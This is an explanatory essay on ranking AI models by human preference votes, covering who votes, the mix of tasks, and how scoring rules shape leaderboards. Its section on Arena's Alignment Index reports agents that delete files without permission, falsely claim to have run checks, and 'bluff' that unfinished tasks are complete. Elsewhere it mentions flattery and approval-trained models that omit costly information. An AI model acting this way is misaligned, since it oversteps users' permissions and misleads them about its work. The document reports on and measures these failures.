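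This design addresses several of the problems above. It deliberately includes risky prompts, so failures that are rare in ordinary use occur often enough to study. Workers don't rate satisfaction, so they don't have to decide whether a refusal is more satisfying than a recipe for poison. In a single overall vote, a model can make up for occasional dangerous answers by being more charming the rest of the time, but here the developer gets a separate result for harm and can set a limit on it.

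Raters still need guidance on what counts as harmful. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which people rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. How the model responded, whether by complying or with some kind of refusal, accounted for about 22% of the variation in the ratings, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%. If ethics ratings hardly depend on whether the user means harm, they may again partly measure dislike of refusals.

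Even careful raters with clear instructions miss some harms. A crowd worker can recognise an insult or an offer to help with a burglary, but may not know that a chemical procedure would work or that a program contains a security hole. Evaluators need experts or tests for those cases, as they do when measuring accuracy.

### Arena's Alignment Index

The Alignment Index measures some kinds of safety without asking anyone which model they prefer. Its sessions come from Agent Mode, in which a model works through a task in many steps with tools such as web search and a command line. Arena defines three failures that the index measures:

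- Unauthorised action means doing something beyond the user's request or permissions.
- False attribution means attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence.
- Deceptive completion means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't.

The first edition, from 8 October 2026, compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and said that newer generations were doing better. It also found that leading models still deleted files without permission and falsely reported running checks.

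Arena's other agent rankings don't use pairwise votes either, but they still depend partly on users' approval. They consider whether users finally mark a task as a success and whether users praise the agent more often than they complain. In its June 2026 account of the method, Arena described agents that present a partly finished job as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the work, which these rankings would record as a success, whereas the Alignment Index is meant to count bluffing as a failure.

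On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on task completion, praise, response to corrections and recovery from failed commands, and Arena reported alignment on a separate page. A company that chooses a coding agent from the index alone could pick one that finishes more tasks but also takes more unauthorized actions on the company's files.

Counting behaviours makes fairly common failures much easier to measure. If Arena had divided its 90,000 sessions equally, each model would have had about 3,300. A failure that occurs in 1.8% of sessions would appear about 60 times, and the margin of error on its rate would be half a percentage point. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would have a 72% chance of never appearing, so evaluators would have to create situations that provoke it.

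The index also covers only part of safety. Its three failures do not include bad advice or flattery, so a model could do well on it and still behave as GPT-4o did in April 2025. It judges unauthorised action by what the user asked for or allowed, so an agent that sends threatening messages to a user's former partner at the user's request has not exceeded its permissions.

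## Whose preferences are counted?

Two groups of raters can report very different preference rates for the same pair of models. Suppose AI enthusiasts prefer a new model to an old one 75% of the time, while the general public chooses each model 50% of the time. If enthusiasts cast a share s of the votes, the new model's preference rate is

75% × s + 50% × (1 − s).

The new model wins 70% of votes in a pool that is 80% enthusiasts and 52.5% in a pool that is 10% enthusiasts. On Arena's scale, these are leads of 147 and 17 points.

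Collecting more votes from the same pool doesn't correct the bias. With 10,000 votes from the pool of mostly enthusiasts, the margin of error on the 70% is only 0.9 percentage points, but the result is still 17.5 points too high for a population in which one person in ten is an enthusiast.

An evaluator who knows which voters are enthusiasts can correct the figure by reweighting the votes. The 8,000 votes from enthusiasts would count for 10% of the result and the other 2,000 for 90%, which gives 52.5%. The margin of error rises to about 2 points because the estimate now depends mostly on the smaller group. Reweighting also assumes that the ordinary people who took part resemble those who didn't, and people who volunteer to compare chatbots may be unusual.

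The 70% is more useful to a company that sells a tool to enthusiasts, and the 52.5% is more useful to a public library choosing a chatbot for its visitors.

### From hired labellers to customers

Developers that hire labellers often depend on a small number of people. *Chatbot Arena* lists Anthropic's 2022 collection of human judgments as 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of almost 2,400 each. Arena's data from January 2024 contained 243,329 conversations from about 90,000 users, fewer than three each. One person's dislike of long answers could noticeably affect Anthropic's data but would have almost no effect on Arena's.

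Public voting sites have many more raters but don't choose them. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Danish comparison survey advertised mostly on channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals. The details volunteers gave about themselves suggested a bias towards young men who worked in AI. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the site's ranking depends partly on who chooses to take part and should be treated as indicative.

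Demographically balanced panels recruit people in set proportions by characteristics such as age and ethnicity. This prevents the young from outnumbering everyone else, but panel members are usually people who do online tasks for money. Subject experts know more about the answers they judge, though they are expensive and have little time.

Customers judge a model in the product where they will use it, but different products attract different people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports an average age of 33 among people whose main assistant is Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The share earning over $100,000 was 20 percentage points higher among Claude's users than among Gemini's. If age affects which answers people like, Anthropic and Google could run the same test on their own users and get different results.

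Customers have also chosen the product, and those who disliked it may have left. The roughly 70% preference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5 came from users of Claude Code. It may predict well how other Claude Code users would react, but is weaker evidence about programmers who use a rival tool.

### Who votes on Arena

Arena's voters are anonymous, so outsiders can only infer who they are from the voting records. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Arena's developers expected their users to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, and accepted that this would bias the sample, according to ZDNet Korea's summary of a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester.

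A small group also cast a large share of the votes. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on pairs of frozen models (versions that do not change) between May 2023 and August 2024. These identifiers averaged roughly 60 votes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier public dataset, where only 115 of 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes.

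Arena derived the identifiers from network addresses, so they do not correspond exactly to people. Students who share a university's address may appear as one very active voter, and someone who votes at home and at work may appear as two people. The site has also grown a great deal since 2024, so its votes may now be less concentrated.

Heavy voters affect a ranking only if their tastes differ from other people's. Suppose the most active 1% of voters prefer a new model 75% of the time and everyone else prefers it 60% of the time. The new model's win rate is 63.3% if every vote counts equally and about 60.2% if every person counts equally. The difference is 23 points on Arena's scale, slightly more than the gap between the first and fifth models in November 2026. We don't know whether Arena's heavy voters differ from the rest by this much, or in which direction.

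### PRISM and the effect of region

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Some were recruited in samples meant to match the British and American populations, and the rest were recruited from across world regions. In late 2023, participants talked to a total of 21 models. They chose their own topics within three categories: anything at all, their values, and controversial issues. Up to four models answered each opening message in about 50 words or fewer, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

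The rankings changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Seven places is a large move in a ranking of only 21 models.

Some of that movement may be chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models' scores varied too much to give a clear order. Groups also tended to ask about different things. Older people, for example, talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, so a model could do well in one group because it handled that group's favourite subjects well. But subject matter does not explain all the differences, because people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in their preferences.

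OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena's data when Kirk and colleagues ranked both sets of models by the same method. PRISM's more varied group of raters may be one reason. But PRISM also had more controversial conversations and fewer programming questions, and its 50-word limit gave models less opportunity to win votes with long answers. The comparison can't show which of these differences explain the result.

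Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of participants at random, picked each group's highest-rated model, and checked how well it suited the wider population. Groups of ten chose poorly more often than groups of 100. When only American men chose, their choice tended to be worse for the American sample as a whole. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the average person than a representative group of 100, but worse for people who were not white.

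When Americans compared the model they chose most often with three others, they picked it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from choosing at random, but they still preferred another model's answer more than half the time.

### HUMAINE and the effect of age

A later study had enough participants to compare several traits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking run by the research-recruitment company Prolific. Its 23,404 British and American participants compared 28 models. The researchers set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and paid participants £9 an hour.

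Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then chose an overall winner or declared a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each language model has a general score plus an adjustment for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted the groups by their share of the population in census data, as in the enthusiast example above.

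Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance would produce some differences even if every group had identical tastes, but the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for each group, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why the average difference was about twice as large for age as for ethnicity.

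The difference could be large. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people and led in the older groups of both countries.

Older participants also called ties slightly more often, in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities young people use to tell models apart may matter less to others.

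A move of 2.8 places can result from a small change in votes. In Arena's November 2026 ranking, the top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other, so moving that far among them took about seven points, equivalent to a win rate rising from 50% to 51%. Rank shifts show that groups would choose different winners, but a developer needs each group's preference rate to know how strongly the groups disagree.

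Measuring a small group's preferences reliably requires many votes for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) later used HUMAINE votes on 15 models, including 2,826 votes from American political independents. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so each pair had about 27 of those votes on average. A preference rate based on 27 votes has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

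HUMAINE covered only two countries and did not set quotas by gender or education. We can therefore conclude only that age mattered more than the two traits the researchers compared it with, not that it matters more than every other trait.

### SEAL Showdown beside Arena

Scale AI presented SEAL Showdown, its preference ranking, as an alternative to sites that rely on enthusiasts. The voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's data-labelling platform. They get free use of the company's chat application and may decline to vote. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that voting is unpaid but that contributors see the free access as a perk.

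Because Scale AI knows who its contributors are, it can describe them in more detail than Arena can describe its visitors. In September 2025, 32.3% of Scale AI's contributors were in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. Their median age was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. Scale AI also reported that 88.6% had a college education, a category that includes current students. Showdown's voters are spread across the world, but they are younger and better educated than the general public.

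Showdown's votes are less concentrated than Arena's were. About 60% of users had judged three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of all votes.

*Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) reported which models led in each group but not how many places they moved. ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with Claude and Gemini among those over 50. By region, ChatGPT led in Europe, tied with Claude and Gemini in Africa and Oceania, and tied with Claude elsewhere. Gemini also did better with people who did not use English.

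Small samples may account for some of these ties. When a group casts fewer votes, the margins of error are wider and more likely to overlap, so models are more likely to tie. Gemini tied for the lead in Africa and Oceania, the two regions with the fewest users, and among people over 50, who are also a small part of the pool. It could have done so without being more popular in these groups than elsewhere. The age result is more convincing because HUMAINE also found that Gemini did better among older people.

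It is harder to tell how much Showdown's voters differ from Arena's. The table compares five models' positions in Scale AI's ranking of 4 March 2026 with their positions on Arena on 8 April, as listed in MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026).

| Model | Showdown, 4 March | Arena, 8 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 2 | 11 |
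| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 5 |

The Arena positions are lower partly because Arena's list included newer models that were not on Showdown, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which held the top two places under different settings. Of the five models in the table, Gemini 3 Pro ranked highest on Arena and joint lowest on Showdown. The other four are in the same order on both lists, allowing for Showdown's tie at the top.

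The difference is larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared third place on Showdown but was outside Arena's top 18. The voters may have little to do with this gap, because adjusting for style changes the model's position a great deal. In an earlier Showdown ranking, it shared first place without the adjustment and came 12th with it. The five weeks between the two lists and the different prompts on each site could also contribute to the gap.

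Scale AI investigated another disagreement after its users ranked the reasoning version of GPT-5 near the bottom. It asked annotators to write prompts specifically to test GPT-5 against 12 other models, with 55 to 84 comparisons per model. GPT-5 lost most of the decisive comparisons against 11 of them and won only 25% of those against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scale AI concluded that its usual setting, in which people vote during their own conversations, did not explain the low ranking. But the experiment changed what the raters were trying to do, and it doesn't show how a different population would have voted.

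### Experts and ordinary voters

*Chatbot Arena* tested the quality of its crowd's votes by asking experts to judge 160 of the same comparisons. Ordinary voters agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time. Experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time on one set of comparisons and 89.8% on another. The paper concluded that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert judgment.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages may suggest. With only 160 comparisons, chance could account for several percentage points of any difference. Agreement can also be high just because one model is much stronger. If experts and ordinary voters each choose the stronger model 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of comparisons even if their choices are otherwise unrelated.

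*VisionArena* (2024) found similar results for questions about images when it checked users' votes against those of doctoral students on 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, users agreed with the students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. On a larger set, the ranking based on the students' votes had a correlation of 0.87 with the public ranking.

These experts did not necessarily specialize in the subjects they judged. VisionArena's experts were doctoral students, and Zheng and colleagues also counted their 58 MT-Bench raters as experts because most were graduate students, whom they expected to be more skilled than crowd workers. A graduate student may read two answers about blood thinners more carefully than a casual visitor would and still not know which dose is safe.

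Average agreement could therefore be high even if voters judge specialised questions poorly. Suppose voters and specialists agree on 80% of everyday comparisons but only 50% of specialised ones, no better than chance. If one comparison in ten is specialised, they will agree on 77% overall, which is within the range Arena's researchers reported.

A programming experiment by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence that this can happen. People accepted more of a model's wrong programs after it was trained on human approval. Specialists can also disagree, as the experts who compared research reports did. Replacing crowds with specialists would remove some mistakes, but some questions would still have no single correct vote.

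### Professional work in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval addresses the problem by asking professionals to compare finished pieces of work from their own field. Industry professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped develop the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which describes a variant of the test. Models have to produce work such as documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets.

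An accountant comparing two spreadsheets can look for missing costs and broken formulas that a casual visitor might not notice. Professionals can also compare a model's work with that of a person in the same job, and a 50% preference rate against a competent human professional is better evidence of a model's usefulness than 50% against an unknown chatbot.

When a professional compares two responses, the result is still a preference, and the professional can miss a hidden error or favour a familiar layout. They may also want something different from the person who will use the work. A lawyer might prefer a contract that covers every remote possibility, while the client wants one they can understand. An evaluator could ask lawyers whether the contract is legally sound and clients whether they can follow it.

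### Does a good judge need a doctorate?

Two of Arena's founders, Ion Stoica and Anastasios Angelopoulos, defended crowd voting. Stoica said that almost all the experts the team asked to evaluate models refused because they had no time. Angelopoulos argued that the world was moving away from treating experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without doctorates could have valuable opinions, ZDNet Korea reported.

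The opposing argument is that untrained voters can't assess a specialised answer, however many of them vote. Combining votes cancels out mistakes only when voters err in different directions. If most people find the wrong explanation of a drug interaction more convincing, a million votes will put it ahead more reliably than a hundred would.

Angelopoulos's argument works well for requests such as a bedtime story, where the answer only has to satisfy the person who asked. Arena's visitors also include specialists, who may ask about their own fields. But in the main ranking, a pharmacist's vote on a question about medicines counts the same as anyone else's.

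When an answer needs checking, the voter's problem is a lack of time or a way to check it, rather than the lack of a doctorate. A patient with a reliable drug reference might judge answers to a drug question better than a tired doctor with only thirty seconds.

Stoica's difficulty in finding experts is a good reason not to ask them to judge everything. At five minutes per comparison, experts would have needed about 770,000 hours to judge the 9.2 million comparisons behind Arena's November 2026 text ranking. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons from one specialised field would take them about 83 hours. If they agreed with the original voters 80% of the time, that sample would be large enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

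## How much does the mix of tasks decide the result?

Two groups of people with identical tastes can report different preference rates for the same two models if one group mostly asks for recipes and the other mostly asks for code. Suppose every prompt in a test belongs to exactly one kind of task. If w is the share of comparisons on one kind and p is the new model's preference rate on that kind, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

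w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The table gives invented rates for a new model against an old one, along with two possible mixes of tasks.

| Kind of task | New model's preference rate | Share of tasks, general chatbot | Share of tasks, engineering firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| Writing | 48% | 20% | 20% |
| Coding | 75% | 5% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 80% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall rate** | | **48.9%** | **65.1%** |

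The chatbot's users narrowly prefer the old model, and the firm's engineers clearly prefer the new one. On Arena's scale, the new model is 8 points behind among the users and 108 points ahead among the engineers, although both groups compare the same two models and all the raters have the same tastes.

A much smaller change in the mix would also change the winner. Coding and mathematics make up 10% of the chatbot's tasks. If that share rose above 13.6%, with the other proportions unchanged, the new model would win overall.

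A model's overall win rate always lies between its lowest and highest win rates on individual kinds of task. A model that wins on every kind of task therefore wins with any mix, and the mix can change the winner only when each model is preferred on at least one kind of task.

Dropping ties can also change the mix, because each task's weight becomes its share of the decisive votes. Suppose 40% of the casual chats above end in a tie, compared with 10% of the other comparisons. Casual chat then makes up 61% of the decisive votes instead of 70%, and the new model's rate rises from 48.9% to 50.0%.

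### o1-preview and GPT-4o

OpenAI reported a split of this kind in September 2024, when it introduced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, human trainers who compared its answers with GPT-4o's in a blind test preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they preferred GPT-4o in "personal writing".

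OpenAI concluded that o1-preview was not suited to every use. An overall preference percentage would have hidden this, and OpenAI could have raised or lowered that percentage by changing the number of personal-writing prompts.

The trainers also judged only challenging prompts. Both models can probably calculate a restaurant tip, so o1-preview's margin in mathematics might have been smaller on everyday arithmetic.

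### Arena's rankings in October 2026

Arena's separate rankings show how much a model's position can depend on the task. The table uses ITHome's figures for 5–11 October 2026. In the last column, 0% is the average model.

| Model | Text | Coding prompts | Web development | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1st, 1,525 ± 9 | 1st, 1,562 ± 17 | 9th, 1,678 ± 15 | 8th, 9.3% ± 2.4 |
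| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3rd, 1,504 ± 3 | 4th, 1,550 ± 6 | below 10th | below 10th |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4th, 1,504 ± 4 | 2nd, 1,551 ± 7 | below 10th | 9th, 8.9% ± 1.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | below 10th | 8th, 1,545 ± 20 | 4th, 1,755 ± 15 | 6th, 11.7% ± 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | below 10th | 9th, 1,542 ± 12 | 2nd, 1,786 ± 11 | 3rd, 13.1% ± 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16th, 1,488 ± 5 | 10th, 1,540 ± 7 | 14th, 1,654 ± 6 | 18th, 3.8% ± 0.6 |

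ITHome warns readers not to compare scores across rankings, so Argon's score of 1,678 in web development does not mean that it is better at building websites than at conversation.

Argon ranks above Astra on text but below it on web development. Astra was outside the text top ten, so it had at most 1,494 points, and Argon should beat it on at least 54% of text prompts. In web development, Astra led Argon by 108 points, give or take about 19, and should win 65% of the time.

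We can use these rates to estimate which model would suit someone who does both kinds of work. If Astra had exactly 1,494 points in text, it would win more than half of the comparisons once websites made up about 23% of the person's requests. If its score were lower, websites would need to make up a larger share. This estimate assumes the person has the same tastes as the voters in both rankings.

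On coding prompts, Argon led Astra by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 21, so the two may be equally popular. Rankings there generally mean little, since the models from second to eighth were within six points of one another. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 12th to fifth in a week, but its score of 1,550 had a margin of error of 16 points either way. A few hundred new votes could have moved it that far even if voters' opinion of it had not changed.

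On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first in Arena's creative-writing ranking with 1,525 points, but it was eighth in the overall text ranking and outside the top fifteen for software. A novelist and a programmer who each picked the top model for their own work would choose differently. But Fable 5.2 led the second-placed model in creative writing by only four points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.6%, so the novelist would lose little by choosing the runner-up.

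### What people ask on Arena

Software has a lot of weight in Arena's overall text ranking. The software and IT category had 3,086,586 votes on 22 November, a third of the 9.2 million in the whole ranking. Creative writing had 1,508,322, or 16%.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public description of the mix, based on 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The researchers used a language model to describe the topic of each prompt in a few words, then automatically sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters of similar topics. Another language model grouped the clusters into 53 categories under eight headings, and the researchers moved 13% of the clusters by hand to correct its work.

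Programming and related AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts. The rest covered subjects such as physics, fiction, tax, travel, religion and home repairs. Jung and colleagues see this as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented, and say their needs may differ from those of most users.

The mix of tasks could matter a great deal to a company with few programmers. If a new model wins 75% of programming comparisons and 46% of all others, its overall win rate is 54.7% when programming makes up 30% of comparisons, but 47.5% when it makes up 5%.

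Arena's own categories are harder to use as weights because they can overlap. In its published data, each prompt is labeled for traits such as containing code or concerning mathematics. A request for a program that solves an equation could have both labels, so the category shares need not add up to 100%, and a weighted sum of Arena's category results could count some votes twice. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each prompt in a single cluster.

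A label can also cover very different requests. Jung and colleagues used a language model to sort 8,035 prompts that Arena had labelled as mathematics, and it classified only 2,773 as having a definite, checkable answer. A company that needs correct calculations would learn more from those 2,773 than from the whole category.

### Removing short, common and sensitive prompts

Filtering prompts changes the weights, since it gives the removed prompts a weight of zero. If a filter removes a share f of all prompts, the rate on the full set would have been

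(1 − f) × rate on the prompts that remain + f × rate on the prompts removed.

If the prompts that OpenAI removed from its GPT-4 test had made up a fifth of the original set, and labellers had chosen each model equally often on them, GPT-4's preference rate would have been 66.2% instead of 70.2%.

Filtering out greetings makes sense because voters evidently make arbitrary choices between similar answers, even when they can declare a tie. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts in Arena's data that contained only a greeting. The two answers usually differed very little, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time.

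Greetings have little effect on a large ranking, however, because they made up less than 1% of the prompts. A popular test question, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", also has little effect. It appeared 205 times in slightly different wordings, but a model that won all 205 comparisons instead of half would raise its win rate across the whole dataset by less than 0.1 percentage points. Jung and colleagues warn that such repetition can distort rankings. The risk is greater in a narrow category, because the 400 clusters contained about 340 prompts on average and 205 near-copies could decide the result in one of them.

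Removing every common prompt would be a mistake if many people needed the same thing. When thousands of people ask for help with a cover letter, the repetition shows how much that task matters to them. But most people who ask the strawberry question already know the answer and are testing the model.

Filtering out sensitive prompts tends to help cautious models, because raters usually vote against refusals. An evaluator can't undo this by reweighting, since the removed prompts have no votes.

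### One answer and a long task

A vote on a single answer can miss differences that matter over many steps. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and another 98% of the time. If raters always notice an error and otherwise vote at random, they will prefer the first model's single answers 50.5% of the time.

If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model will finish correctly 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the second 36.4% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The same raters, judging finished tasks, would prefer the first model 62% of the time. Real models can often correct a mistake, so the gap may be smaller, but that ability also shows up only over several steps.

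Arena's Agent Mode records how models handle such work. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool uses, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. Voters could hardly read two results of that size side by side.

Agent Mode therefore doesn't ask users to compare models. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and measures five things:

- whether the user finally marks the task as a success;
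- whether the user praises the work more often than they complain;
- whether the user accepts the model's response to a correction;
- how quickly the model recovers after a command fails;
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each of the five measures, Arena takes the result in sessions assigned to one model and subtracts the average result across all models. It then averages the five differences to get that model's "net improvement", the percentage in the last column of the October table.

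Without random assignment, people with hard tasks might choose the model with the best reputation, which would then fail more often. With random assignment and enough sessions, every model gets about the same mix of tasks. But that mix is specific to Arena, where writing code made up 17.5% of tasks, research 10.8%, planning 10.6%, images and video 10.2%, documents 9.1% and debugging 8.9%.

The weights given to the five measures also affect the ranking. In the week ending 11 October, Argon scored higher than Astra on all three measures that depend on the user's reaction, although the differences were within the margins of error. Argon came eighth on the average of all five measures, but it would have come first among the top ten if Arena had averaged only those three. ITHome reported that Argon rarely tried to use tools that didn't exist, so its score for failed commands probably lowered its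 rank. Arena changed how it scores failed commands on 12 October.

Rankings in Agent Mode can differ greatly from those based on votes on single answers, even within programming. Fable 5.2 was outside the top fifteen for software prompts on 22 November, but it was first in Arena's Coding Index for agents, 107 points ahead of second place. Gemini 4 Carbon was first for software prompts and seventh in the index.

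The better agent, Fable 5.2, took an hour and cost $33.11 on a typical coding task, compared with 17 minutes and $2.17 for Gemini 4 Carbon. A developer might prefer Fable 5.2's work and still use Carbon for most jobs.

### Letting users set the weights

If the right mix depends on the user, a leaderboard could let users choose it. Jung and colleagues built an interface that does this with Arena's votes. Users select categories, remove subcategories they don't need, and give extra weight to the ones that matter most. The ranking changes with each choice, and users can read the prompts behind each result.

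Model rankings vary enough between categories to make separate rankings useful. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking in each of their 53 categories with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for front-end web development and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for data processing could have overlooked them.

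Ten people tried the interface, including AI engineers, a data analyst and a university lecturer. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they chose. Another, who wanted a model to teach mathematics, left out topics too advanced for the students. These interviews suggest that practitioners can use the interface sensibly, but the researchers did not check whether anyone's final choice worked better in practice.

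The main drawback of ranking models by category is that each ranking uses fewer votes, so its scores are less precise. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a category with a quarter of the votes has a margin about twice as wide. In October, ITHome listed 4,892 text votes for Argon and a margin of 9 points. On coding prompts, Argon had 1,233 votes and a margin of 17 points. Combining conditions reduces the number of votes further. In Arena's ranking for prompts that are both hard and in English, the top model had 1,022 votes and a margin of 19 points, about as large as the gap between first and fifth place in the overall text ranking.

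Reweighting has a similar cost even when the user keeps every category. The variance of a weighted rate is

w₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …,

where n is the number of votes on each kind of task. Suppose the general chatbot at the start of this section supplied 10,000 votes, of which 500 were on coding and 500 on mathematics. The engineering firm could reweight them to its own mix and get 65.1%, but those 1,000 votes would now determine 60% of the result. The margin of error would be 1.6 percentage points, about what the firm would get from 3,000 votes collected in the right mix.

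That is still precise enough to show that the engineers would prefer the new model. Precision becomes a problem when users pick narrow categories or compare models with similar scores. One of the ten participants found that a Kimi model had won every comparison in a category on mathematics teaching, but disregarded this because there were so few votes. A less careful user might have chosen that model. Another participant added related categories until there seemed to be enough evidence.

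Searching many categories also turns up false specialists. With 53 models and 53 categories, there are 2,809 combinations, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 140 of them even if no model had any special strength. Some specialists are real, however. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where its record of 138 wins and 30 losses was too far above its usual record to be explained by luck.

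Weighting a category more heavily doesn't make its votes more accurate. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to mathematical questions and kept the cases where the models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. A user who gives mathematics a weight of 100% will still get a ranking based on which answers people liked. Jung and colleagues suggest that future tools let users choose a different measure for each category, such as correctness for mathematics and preference for fiction.

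Users can also choose weights badly, or to get the answer they want. A manager who favours one model could adjust the sliders until it comes first, just as someone could favour a model on a public leaderboard by choosing prompts that suit it. To guard against this, a company could count how many requests of each kind appear in its own records and use those counts to fix the weights before anyone sees the ranking. If its most important category had only a few dozen votes, it could ask its staff to compare the leading models on those tasks instead of relying on Arena's visitors.

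## What is lost when all votes become one score per model?

A model can beat another in a direct vote and still get a lower score. Suppose 100 voters compare three models, and 55 rank them A, B, C while the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 55 to 45 |
| A against C | A wins 55 to 45 |
| B against C | B wins 100 to 0 |

A beats both rivals, but its average win rate is only 55%, while B's is (45% + 100%)/2 = 72.5%. The Bradley–Terry model also ranks B first. If voters judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B 92 points above A on Arena's scale. That lead implies B would beat A 63% of the time, although B won only 45% of their comparisons.

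Removing C and its votes from the ranking puts A 35 points ahead of B, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or B. The order also depends on how often voters see each pair. With C included, A would come first only if voters saw A against B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs.

According to Singh and colleagues, Arena effectively retired 205 of its 243 public models between January 2024 and April 2025 by cutting their traffic to almost nothing, without announcing it. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) experimented on stored votes and found that deleting an influential model could reorder many of the others.

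A company that needs one chatbot for all 100 people might reasonably choose B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 voters put A last. But a developer considering replacing B with A needs to know that 55 of the 100 would prefer A, when it would expect 37 from the scores.

### The Borda count

B wins in this example because the scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranking three candidates gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. Each model's total equals the number of comparisons it won in the table.

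Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry model always ranks options by total wins when there are unlimited votes and every pair is equally likely to appear. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. When all pairs appear equally often, a model with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

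Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on training, where developers fit the same formula to people's choices and then reward a chatbot for high-scoring answers. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to omit the grants, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for those who need the money.

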